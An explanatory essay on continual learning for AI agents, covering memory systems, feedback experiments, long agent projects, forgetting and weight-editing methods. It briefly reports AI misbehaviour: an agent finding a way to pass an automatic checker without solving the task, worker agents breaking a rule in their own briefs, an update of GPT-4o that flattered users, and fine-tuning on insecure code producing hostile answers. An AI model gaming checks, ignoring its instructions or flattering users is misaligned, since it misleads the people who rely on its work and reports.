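*Compaction* discards information before anyone knows what will matter. Tablan and colleagues cite a finding from *Facts as First Class Objects* that compaction lost 60 per cent of the facts. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* that it can also silently remove constraints. If the summary leaves out "don't email the client's lawyers", nothing in the new context shows that a rule is missing.

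Developers can also train a model to manage its own context. In *Context-Folding*, an agent carries out each subtask separately, which keeps the working details out of its main context. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two related methods from the same year: AgentFold, which trains the model to fold up recent parts of its history, and SUPO, which trains it to condense its records of tool use. This training changes the weights before deployment and can leave them fixed afterwards. But if the reward depends on one task, the model learns to keep what that task needs, and the reward gives no credit for keeping an editor's odd correction that will matter in six months.

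### When stored experience makes a system worse

Zeng and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with each of seven memory systems, including their own, Hippocam, and with none. In simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and science experiments (ScienceWorld), the agents first did a series of practice tasks, then did the target tasks with whatever they had stored. In StreamBench, they answered 150 questions on medical diagnosis and 150 on choosing a software tool, and received the right answer after each one. Zeng and colleagues also tested whether experience from the household tasks alone helped with the science experiments, and how well each system retained information over long interactions.

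| System | Household tasks (%) | Science (%) | Diagnosis and tools (%) | Science after household practice only (%) | Memory over long interactions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory system | 78.4 | 66.9 | 69.0 | – | – |
| HiAgent | 85.1 | 56.7 | 69.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| Mem0 | 87.3 | 58.6 | 69.3 | 51.7 | 3.3 |
| A-Mem | 95.5 | 87.2 | 79.0 | 42.1 | 1.1 |
| Letta | 85.1 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
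| ReasoningBank | 85.1 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 53.3 | 2.2 |
| ACE | 97.8 | 91.9 | 75.0 | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| Hippocam | 97.8 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 78.9 | 88.7 |

In the science experiments, Mem0 scored 8 points below the plain model and HiAgent scored 10 points below it. Both had helped with household tasks, so their effect depends on the task. HiAgent replaces the record of each finished subgoal with a summary, which might leave out a detail that a later step of an experiment needs.

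Experience from a different kind of work may do more damage. When they had only experience from household tasks to draw on, six of the seven systems scored lower on science than the plain model had in the main test, and ACE's score fell from 91.9 to 62.7. The comparison is rough because the two tests were run differently. Still, an agency that moved its AI translator from letters to contracts might do better to start with empty notes.

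ACE was the best system for science but scored zero for memory over long interactions, presumably because its playbook records how to act and leaves out what people said. An AI replacing the accountant would need to remember both. Hippocam was the most consistent system. It summarises finished work, and later summarises the summaries, but keeps the originals so that the agent can look up details. This avoids the permanent loss caused by compaction, though the agent still has to detect that something is missing.

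Zeng and colleagues had an interest in Hippocam doing well, and they had to adapt some of the rival systems to the tests. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence. The drops of 8 and 10 points are harder to dismiss, but another team should try to reproduce them.

### Learning from customers' cases

Tablan and colleagues tested whether ordinary feedback is enough for a model with fixed weights to improve. They work at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the study. Their agents attempted all 97 of τ-bench's banking tasks in each of four successive rounds. The agents without memory could search the bank's policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. Some agents with memory were told only whether they had succeeded (a verdict), while others also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure (a correction). The table gives the average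 success rate over the four rounds.

| Model | No memory (%) | Verdicts (%) | Corrections (%) | Notes from the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | Not tested | 39.7 | 31.4 |

Corrections helped both models considerably. Sonnet solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, while Mistral went from 9 to 23. The averages understate this improvement because they include the first round, when the notes contained nothing about the task. Verdicts alone gave a small and uncertain benefit of 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 7.2).

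The same figures show that models can still fail often after someone gives them the right answer. In the fourth round, Sonnet failed about half the tasks, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. When Mistral with corrections solved a task in one round, it solved it again in the next only 65 per cent of the time.

The agents didn't get better at tasks they hadn't tried before. Late in the first round, the store contained lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the success rate in that round was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. They also argue that the system does more than store answers, because its rules describe situations and the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time. That is fair, and a bank would benefit from such a system, because many of its customers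 have the same problem. But Patel valued his editors for a more general kind of improvement, and this experiment provides no evidence of it.

In the last column, each model used a frozen copy of the notes that the other had built up from corrections. Even Sonnet gained from the notes of Mistral, a much weaker model. Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, partly because it had a full set from the first attempt. Sonnet's notes were probably also better, since Mistral's best round with its own notes reached only 23.7 per cent. Each model, given the other's notes, succeeded about 31 per cent of the time on tasks that it had never solved alone but the other had, though one model's figure is based on only seven tasks.

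Employers benefit when memory transfers from one model to the next, because a new model comes out every few months. A new model can use the old model's notes, but normally not its KV cache. But the notes can also hurt performance. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model scored lower with another model's notes than with no memory, because the notes also contained the other model's habits.

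The feedback in this study was immediate and always correct. The translator's client gives no feedback on most letters, and some of her edits are probably accidents. Each condition also ran only once, so the results need repeating.

### Ten days with one human visit a day

A bank customer's case takes minutes, but Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce gave an agent a research project that took ten days, with a person checking in once a day. The agent had to reproduce a published finding that reinforcement learning collapses if a model learns from attempts made by too old a version of itself, and that a certain correction prevents this.

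A timer started a lead agent at intervals the agent chose. Each time, the lead agent read the project's files, decided what to do, gave written briefs to worker agents and updated the files before stopping. It could read at most forty lines of any log, so workers had to summarise the rest. Before each experiment, it wrote down what would count as success and when to stop. A separate agent with no history of the project reviewed the plans, and once found a way to satisfy the automatic checker without solving the task.

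The lead agent woke 211 times and lost its context 47 times, and each time it resumed from the files. The project took about 40 experiments and 438 worker sessions, and it reproduced the published result at two model sizes. This is good evidence that an agent can finish a long project despite losing its context.

Notes also changed how the agents worked. After three sessions, a training run was taking 958 seconds per step, and the agents had not found out why it was so slow. The lead agent then wrote down six possible causes and sent new directions every half hour. One worker cut the time to 180 seconds per step, and cheaper workers could then follow the written recipe.

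Another episode shows the limits of a written rule. A worker that was supposed to watch a training run stopped too early, which could leave expensive machines idle. Every worker's brief then included a rule against this, but it happened again. The problem ended only when the software prevented such a worker from stopping. An accounts department can enforce some rules this way, such as by blocking payments without an invoice, but the translator's client can't do the same for her preferences.

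The agent also escalated 25 questions, nine of which only the person could decide, so the work was only partly automated. Nijkamp and colleagues describe the project as an existence proof and call what happened accumulation, not learning. They ran it once and did not compare it with a run without the notes, so the project can't show how much the notes improved the work beyond keeping it going.

### The proofs of 2026

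The most impressive long projects by AI agents so far are in mathematics. They use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The agents followed an approach that mathematicians had set out in 1995. In the blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a mathematician who had been working on his own Lean proof of the theorem congratulates Anthropic on completing theirs.

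*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt to reconstruct a proof of Fermat's theorem, in which 1,000 agents used general tools and a shared database. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). Anthropic supplied 60 statements to prove, an outline of the argument, the definitions and 47 results from the earlier work. Within ten minutes, the lead agent had set up database tables for tasks, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. An agent had earlier given the hardest statement less than a 1 per cent chance of completion. About 750 agents split it into 2,418 subtasks, and the agents finished the whole proof in 28.7 hours.

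On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several separate programs checked the proof itself. Anthropic staff later cut it to about 76,000 lines, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, checked the short version and found no errors. The computer verification is very strong, but human understanding of the proof lags behind. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no journal had published a complete readable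 account by December, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize.

A person also took part throughout. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he found a central idea of the argument and Claude then worked out a crucial part, far outpacing him near the end. He used an internal version of Claude, which Anthropic could have updated during those weeks, so the proof may not be the work of a model with fixed weights.

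thezvi, Mowshowitz's newsletter, lists another result from November, Anthropic's proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. It gives no information about independent checks, so that proof deserves less weight for now.

These projects show that agents can produce work far larger than any context window. But a Lean library is close to an ideal external memory. The checker rejects faulty proofs before anyone relies on them, and other agents can use a proven result without knowing how its proof works. By contrast, no program will reject the translator's note about "please" if it is slightly wrong, and the error may spread to every letter.

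The mathematicians also fixed the goal in advance, and the agents could retry any number of times, as AlphaProof could. Almost none of the necessary knowledge was specific to one workplace or one person's habits. Moving a program from one programming language to another has similar advantages if the old program comes with good tests. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that AI needs a new kind of memory for long projects, but much weaker evidence about jobs like the translator's.

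### Whether notes can carry a skill

Nearly everyone accepts that notes can carry facts and instructions, but people disagree about whether they can also carry skills. Patel's saxophone story is one version of the objection that some expertise can't be passed on as text and has to be compressed into the model's weights.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system should store what it learns in both notes and the model's weights. Changing the weights often risks catastrophic forgetting, so a system shouldn't rely on that alone. But a store of notes either grows without limit or has to drop things that may turn out to matter, and a frozen model can't adapt if the work changes fundamentally. They propose saving new experience outside the model, where it can be used immediately, and only rarely going back over the store to train the model on what has proved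 useful in general. They compare this to the brain, where the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex absorbs general knowledge slowly.

For the translator, that would mean a note about "please" in the first month and perhaps, after a year of letters, a small change to the weights that captures the client's whole style. This is a sensible design, but the paper is a proposal and doesn't show that the slow step works. It also doesn't establish how much an employer would lose by using only the notes.

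The case for "prosaic" continual learning is that an employer would lose little if a model stored what it learned on the job in notes rather than in its weights. During reinforcement learning, developers could let the model write notes after one task, give it those notes for a related task, and reward it for doing well on both. The model would then learn before release what is worth writing down, including occasional corrections that seem unimportant at the time. The general skill would be in the weights, and the notes would only have to adapt it to one workplace. Clients could also keep their notes private and delete them when they wished, which is much harder once information is in the weights.

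The experiments above give each side some support. Sonnet used corrections better than Mistral did, gaining 20 per cent of the available improvement (the normalised gain) compared with Mistral's 11 per cent. If that pattern holds for other models, notes will become more useful as models improve, even without a new method of storing experience. Salesforce's recipe for the training run also shows that text can pass on a procedure that took skill to discover.

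On the other hand, agents sometimes broke rules that were in their own instructions, and working on one case did not measurably help the bank's agents with a different one. The objection predicts this lack of general improvement. But the banking tasks had little in common, so working on one might not have helped even a person much with another.

An experiment on the translator's job could distinguish between these explanations. One copy of the model would get a year of the client's edits as notes and examples, and another would have the same edits trained into its weights. Both would then translate letters of a kind new to both. If the trained copy stayed clearly ahead even after the best model had rewritten the notes, the objection would be right about that job. If the two did equally well, the agency could keep its notes and avoid the risks of retraining.

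## Writing experience into the weights

An agency could already train its AI translator on a year of the kitchen appliance maker's edits. The client's style would then be in the weights, and nobody would have to write a rule about "please" and "must". But the same training can make the model worse at other things it does well.

### Why new training damages old abilities

Training moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. That direction comes from the *gradient*, which measures how the error changes as each weight changes. If the current examples include no safety manuals, the gradient contains no information about safety manuals, even though the model uses the same weights to translate them.

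A hypothetical model has a single weight, *w*, that sets how often it writes "must". The best value is 1 for manuals and 0 for letters, so the error is (*w* − 1)² on manuals and *w*² on letters. The model has already learned manuals, so *w* starts at 1. Each step of training on letters alone subtracts a tenth of the gradient, 2*w*, so *w* falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and reaches 0.11 after ten steps. By then the error on letters has fallen from 1 to 0.01, but the error on manuals has risen from 0 to 0.80.

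This is catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen first documented in 1989. Large language models have billions of weights, but their tasks share those weights in the same way. Transformer reports some evidence that larger models forget more.

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. A developer can do this because it has the original training data, but a client usually can't. *Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, doesn't need the old data. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

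*L*(θ) = *L*_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where θᵢ\* is the weight's value after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how sensitive the old task is to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the one-weight model, where *F* is 2, no value of λ gets both kinds of document right. With λ = 1, training ends at *w* = 0.5, with an error of 0.25 on each kind. With λ = 9, it ends at *w* = 0.9, where the error is small on manuals but 0.81 on letters.

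The penalty works better if the model has a spare weight. Suppose a second weight, *v*, applies only to letters, so the model uses *w* for manuals and *w* + *v* for letters. Plain training on letters moves both weights equally, from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and −0.5, so the model still gets manuals wrong. With the penalty, *F* is 0 for *v* because the model never uses *v* for manuals. Training therefore leaves *w* at 1 and moves *v* to −1, and the model gets both kinds of document right.

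*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) argues that forgetting depends on whether a signal about the current task reaches the weights used for that task. In its experiments, methods with a strong signal forgot nothing, while methods without one, including elastic weight consolidation, forgot a lot. Size mattered less, since one network that forgot nothing had fewer than 100,000 weights. An agency can supply this signal because it knows which client each letter is for. It could keep separate weights for each client, but then a lesson from one client would not help with the next.

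Elastic weight consolidation also protects more weights with each new task. *NeuroSynth* (2026) notes that strong constraints on those weights may make later tasks harder to learn.

Networks can become worse at learning even if nobody protects their old knowledge. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two more, and so on for thousands of pairs. With ordinary training, accuracy on a new pair fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent at the 2,000th pair, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. One cause of this loss of plasticity is that many units in the network stop responding to any input.

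Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, scores each unit's usefulness by the size of its output and of its outgoing weights. At every step it resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units. A reset unit gets random incoming weights, so it can learn something new, and outgoing weights of zero, so the reset doesn't disturb the rest of the network. This kept the networks able to learn, but it doesn't stop them from forgetting.

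Loss of plasticity may matter less to an employer than forgetting does. The networks that showed it were small and declined only after many tasks, and an agency is likely to switch to a new model within a year. Loss of plasticity would matter much more for a system that had to learn for decades.

### Networks that learn while they read

In *test-time training*, a model keeps updating some of its weights while it is in use. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built this into the network's layers. Linear attention adds every token's information to a fixed-size table. Their layers instead contain a small model, *W*, and train it on the text as they read:

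*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(*W*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ),

where η is the step size, ∇ℓ is the gradient and ℓ measures how badly *W* reconstructs one part of the token's information from another. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) later trained part of the main network to predict the next word as it read. Their model's predictions improved with longer texts about as much as a full-attention model's did, and their model ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding an exact detail, which would be a serious weakness in accounting work.

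Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, put a small memory network, *M*, beside the attention layers. Its error is ℓ = ‖*M*(*k*ₜ) − *v*ₜ‖², so it learns to produce each token's value when given its key. The update has two parts:

*S*ₜ = ηₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − αₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

The gradient is large when the memory predicts a token's value badly, so surprising text changes the memory most. The term with η carries some of that surprise forward, because what follows a surprising passage is often worth storing too. The term with α makes old content fade. During ordinary training, the model learns how to set all three coefficients for each token.

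Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, and a token has a key of 1 and a value of 1. With θ = 0.25 and the other two terms switched off, reading the token once moves the memory to 0.5. Reading it again moves the memory only to 0.75, because the memory already predicts half the value. If α is then set to 0.1 and nothing reinforces the memory, it loses half its content within about seven tokens.

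The best version of Titans found a planted fact in 16,000 tokens of text 95 per cent of the time in the hardest test, while three earlier designs with a fixed-size memory never found it. Removing the term that makes stored information fade reduced performance on long texts, so built-in forgetting seems to help.

These updates change weights after deployment, but they don't yet give the translator a lasting memory. Behrouz and colleagues point out in their later work on Nested Learning that what such a module learns is lost once the current context is removed. In practice, the module works like a compressed context window. An agency could save the module's state for each client and load it the next morning, but *Titans* only tests what the model can do within one sequence.

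How much the updates contribute is also in some doubt. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design because Google had not released its code. Adding the memory module improved their models. But when they froze the rest of the network and trained only the memory on new articles, accuracy hardly changed after 50 passes and then slowly fell. They suggest that the frozen layers encode new text in a way that no longer suits the memory as it changes. The models were weak, guessing under 6 per cent of hidden words correctly in the main language test, so the results are a reason to test large versions carefully but do not refute the design.

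*Nested Learning* deals with the gap between attention, which adapts at every token, and the remaining weights, which never change after release. Its *continuum memory system* replaces each fixed block of weights with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Block *b* keeps its weights for *C*_b tokens, then takes one step using everything it has seen since the last update:

θ_b ← θ_b − Σₜ ηₜ∇*L*(θ_b; *x*ₜ),

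where the sum covers those *C*_b tokens and *L* is normally the error in predicting the next token. A fast block might update every few pages and a slow one after a whole book. If the fast block loses the translator's lesson about "please" while working on manuals, a slower block may still hold it, and the fast block can partly recover it from there.

Hope combines this chain with a version of Titans that also learns how to write to its own memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With in-context learning alone, a model lost most of the first language when it learned the second. A variant of Hope that keeps ordinary attention and has three levels of memory did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. This is encouraging for an agency whose translator moves between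 clients and has to learn each new client's work without forgetting the last.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning is probably "just making the model forget a little bit less", and that people still have to prepare the data for it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) similarly argues that Hope postpones forgetting by moving knowledge to more stable blocks, but that its total capacity stays the same. It proposes adding an offline phase, modelled on sleep, in which the model consolidates what it has learned. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz whether his results were enough for continual learning, he said that they might be but that he doubted it.

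### Choosing what to change

Other methods leave the architecture mostly alone and aim to make ordinary fine-tuning less destructive. The most common is the *adapter*. The original weights *W* stay fixed, and training adds a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *A* and *B* are thin matrices. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns and the correction has a width of 16, the adapter contains 0.4 per cent as many numbers as *W*. Removing it restores the original model exactly. While it is active, though, the model can still do worse at other tasks.

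*Sparse memory fine-tuning* limits the damage further. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model in which one layer is a huge table of memory slots, and each token reads only a few of them. To learn a new fact, the method updates only the slots that the new text uses much more than ordinary text does. After the model had learned a series of new facts, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with an adapter and 11 per cent with the sparse method. All three learned the new facts about equally well.

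This is strong evidence that learning a fact needn't cause much forgetting. We can infer less from it about the translator, because the method depends on finding a few slots that ordinary text seldom uses, and a preference for "please" should affect thousands of sentences about different things.

A second problem is that one example is very little to train on. In SEAL (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it and trains on those notes. It then answers questions without seeing the passage again, and reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers. The model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47 per cent after training on its improved notes, slightly more than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But accuracy on earlier passages declined as the model trained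 on new ones, so SEAL needs another method to prevent forgetting.

The kind of training also matters. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to copy answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts. A simple form of the rule is

Δθ ∝ (score − average score) × ∇ log *p*(answer),

which makes an answer more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below.

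*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares models trained on new tasks by reinforcement learning and by supervised training, at equal skill on the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far its answers to the new task had moved from those it would have given before. Reinforcement learning changes the answers less because it starts from ones the model already sometimes gives. Models given supervised training on ideal answers, constructed to stay equally close to the old behaviour, forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning.

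An agency could use this finding by asking the model for several versions of a letter and training it on the one the client would like best. But this only works if at least one version is good. If the model never produces a right answer, there is nothing to reinforce, and that may be the case when it starts learning a new skill.

The published tests of all these methods use models far smaller than the leading ones:

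| Method | What it updates | Largest model tested | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | A small inner model, or part of the network | 1.3 billion weights for the original layers, 3 billion for the later version | Keeping the result after the text ends |
| Titans | A memory network beside the attention layers | 760 million, trained on 30 billion tokens | Lasting memory between sessions, and larger models |
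| Hope | Most of the weights, at different rates | 1.3 billion from scratch, on 100 billion tokens; 8 billion for the variant with attention, after 15 billion further tokens | New skills in real work |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A few slots in one layer | 1.3 billion | Skills and style, as opposed to facts |
| Self-generated training data | An adapter | 7 billion | Long use without forgetting, and learning without ready-made questions |
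| Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning | The model's ordinary weights | 3 billion for text, 7 billion for a robot | Work whose results nobody can score quickly |

### A model that edits another model

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had let GPT-6 Astra edit another model's weights directly, without gradients. They call this weight-space programming. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that they also published the full logs so others can check the work.

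The main test used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated its reasoning until it reached its token limit. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), from iXBT, 93 per cent of its answers on a mathematics test hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the fault to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33 per cent, and the test score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

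Astra had repaired a fault that hid what the model could already do, and the researchers don't claim that it added any mathematical knowledge. The same approach did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, which had no single fault to fix because it seldom got stuck in loops and instead made mistakes in arithmetic and algebra. Hindustan Times reports that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and quotes Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who thinks Astra could do this only because it had been trained on earlier experiments by people.

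For the translator, it matters more whether an editor can put a handful of examples into the weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested this with 16 examples of each of six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or translating it into French. Four leading models edited a model with half a billion weights, which then had to do the task with no examples in its context.

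Astra's edits gave 92.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.3 per cent for putting the examples in the context and 86.5 to 88.2 per cent for four kinds of fine-tuning. Astra had an advantage in this comparison because it already knew the tasks and could write extra examples. When it had to rely on the 16 examples it was given, its edits reached only 81 per cent.

The edits were also brittle. Claude Fable 5.1's edits scored 88.5 per cent with the wording they were designed for, but 13 per cent when the same tasks were written as questions and answers. The unedited model still scored 89 per cent with the examples in its context. The most common kind of edit added a few units that detect the prompt's format and then push the model towards the task, so a new format doesn't trigger them. Telling the editor about four wordings in advance raised the average score across them from 32 to 78 per cent,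 but these edits changed a median of nearly nine million weights and lowered accuracy on the original wording.

Editing weights could become an efficient way to repair a specific fault, and a future model might use it to choose which weights to change when it learns something new. So far it hasn't produced the kind of learning that Patel values in his human editors. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) also warns that an edit may raise a score because the model searched until something worked, without understanding the network. An employer might not care how an edit was found if it worked reliably, but one found by trial and error is harder to trust in untested situations.

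### One update for everyone, or one for each client

A developer can retrain its model on data from many deployments and give everyone the new version, or it can keep separate weights for each user or client. The first approach is already in use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described a fast form of it in September 2025. Its model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and is trained on whether programmers accept or ignore its suggestions. With over 400 million requests a day, Cursor could release a version and gather enough data for the next one in about two hours. A model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

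This is continual learning in the weights at commercial scale, and it shows that frequent updates are practical for a narrow task with plentiful feedback. But training on pooled data teaches the model what users have in common. If half of an agency's clients prefer "please" and half prefer "must", training on all their letters produces the same kind of compromise as in the single-weight example, unless the model also knows which client it is working for. A note in the context can provide this information, as in "prosaic" continual learning.

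Per-client weights could hold the style, but they make the model more expensive to run. To write one token, the processor must read all the model's active weights from memory. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 GB, so a processor that reads 3.2 TB per second can go through them 200 times a second. If 64 users share the weights, each reading can produce a token for every user, or 12,800 tokens a second. If every user has different weights, each reading serves only one user and the total falls to 200. This calculation leaves out the KV cache and the computation, but it shows why developers serve users in batches.

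Storage adds to the cost. Keeping a separate copy of that model for each of 200 clients would take 3.2 TB, or 400 TB for a model with a trillion weights.

Adapters avoid most of this. The processor reads the large shared weights once for all clients, then applies each client's small correction. S-LoRA, a 2023 system, could serve thousands of adapters from a single processor. Separate Titans modules or sparse memory slots could probably work similarly, though Titans also has to store a running record of surprise as large as the memory itself. Hope is much harder to serve efficiently because nearly all its weights can change.

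A large company could also restore the batches by giving all its AI workers the same weights. Renting eight processors at $3 an hour each would cost about $210,000 a year, more than one accountant's salary. Split among fifty AI workers, that would be $4,200 each. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar case for companies that pay for their own continually updated model. Small firms would have to wait for lower prices or use adapters.

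Updates to the weights also don't carry over to a new model. The adapter fits only the weights it was trained on, so when the developer releases a better model, the agency has to train a new adapter for it. That is easy if the agency has kept the client's edits, but hard if the old adapter is the only record of them. Notes do carry over, and an agency that keeps its records for retraining already has much of what an external memory would need.

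Pooled training could carry one client's confidential terms into another client's letters, so developers commonly promise business customers not to train on their data by default. This excludes much of the most useful experience from training. Separate weights for each client prevent such leaks, but if a client asks the agency to delete an email, the agency can be sure of removing its effect only by retraining the adapter without it.

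Feedback is also scarce. Cursor's users judge hundreds of millions of suggestions, while the translator's client may send a few hundred edits a year. When the client sends no edits, it may mean that the letter was good or that nobody read it. SEAL can turn one edit into many training examples, but if the model misinterprets the edit, those examples will repeat the error.

Learning from user feedback can make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed, and that its tests had missed the problem. Transformer also points out that people could deliberately teach a model to be racist if it learned directly from what they told it.

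### Checking a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model before releasing it and rely on the results because its weights don't change afterward. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist quoted in Transformer, warned that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that continues to learn.

Even small changes to the weights need checking. In the experiments by Skianis and Likas, edits by Gemini 4 Argon reduced accuracy on other tasks by 13 points on average, and two of the harmful edits changed fewer than 5,000 weights. In another test, an edit that let the model do sums perfectly also destroyed its ability to predict ordinary text. Changes can also harm a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated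 questions about a fifth of the time.

If an agency updated separate weights for 200 clients every night, it would have 73,000 new versions a year. Testing each at $721, the price of one run through *Continual Learning Exam*, would cost about $53 million, which no agency would pay. It could instead test each new version on a short set of old letters and safety instructions, and go back to the previous version if the scores fell. It could also update monthly and use notes between updates, which would cut the number of versions to 2,400 a year.

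These savings are reasonable for letters, where a bad sentence is annoying and the client will probably notice it. They are riskier for an AI that pays invoices, because a short test is most likely to miss rare failures. If someone has to review each update, the automation is again partial, though one reviewer could handle updates for many clients.

### Algorithm, scale or cost

Forgetting has been a known problem for nearly forty years, and existing methods mostly reduce it without removing it, which supports researchers who think the algorithm is missing. Those who blame scale can say that several recent methods work in small models and that nobody has published a fair test in a large one. Cost best explains why companies don't use some methods that already work. Each of these three explanations fits a different kind of lesson that a model might need to learn.

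An algorithm for writing a client's style or a new set of facts into a model's weights probably already exists. Adapters can learn both, experiments with sparse updates show that forgetting can be small, and training on a model's own good answers should reduce it further. The expense of preparing the data and checking every update holds employers back. For much of this work, keeping notes is also cheaper than updating the weights.

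The main uncertainty about architectures such as Titans and Hope is how they would perform at larger scale. Transformer cites an estimate of about a trillion weights for Gemini 3 Pro, roughly 1,300 times as many as the largest Titans model and 125 times as many as the largest Hope variant. A larger model might have more room for new material, or it might forget more. The overhang essay reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned that Google could build Titans into Gemini. Google may know more than it has published, so the lack of a large public test is only weak evidence that the method fails.

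The case that an algorithm is missing is strongest for skills that build up from a few messy experiences. In every successful test above, someone had already chosen the material, supplied the right answers or set up a way to score attempts. Liu says that human-level learning would also require a system to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve. A campaign manager does this when she decides in October that a lukewarm phone call in July was the first sign that an ally was leaving. Sparse updates could store that lesson without much forgetting, and an adapter could store it in a small number of added weights, but neither would help the system recognize that it should learn from the phone call.

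## Estimating how long a missing innovation would take

A method that would let an AI campaign manager recognise that a phone call is worth learning from may not exist yet. Forecasters can estimate each stage of the wait for one separately, although they can't forecast the discovery itself the way they forecast the price of computing. Researchers must find the idea and show that it works in a large model. Developers must then build it into products that companies can buy. The product must then gather experience, because a system that learns on the job is no better on its first day than one that doesn't.

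### How long two earlier advances took

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. About three years later, in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed what a very large transformer could do. ChatGPT turned the technology into a popular product about two and a half years after that, in November 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up.

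Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that models solved more problems when prompted to write out the steps. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to improve the steps the model wrote. Most of those 32 months probably went into turning the prompting method into a training method, though outsiders can't tell how much of that time was still spent searching for the idea. The product stage was short because OpenAI already had a popular chatbot. Four months after the preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its method.

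| Part of the wait | Transformer | Reasoning models | A new memory method |
|---|---|---|---|
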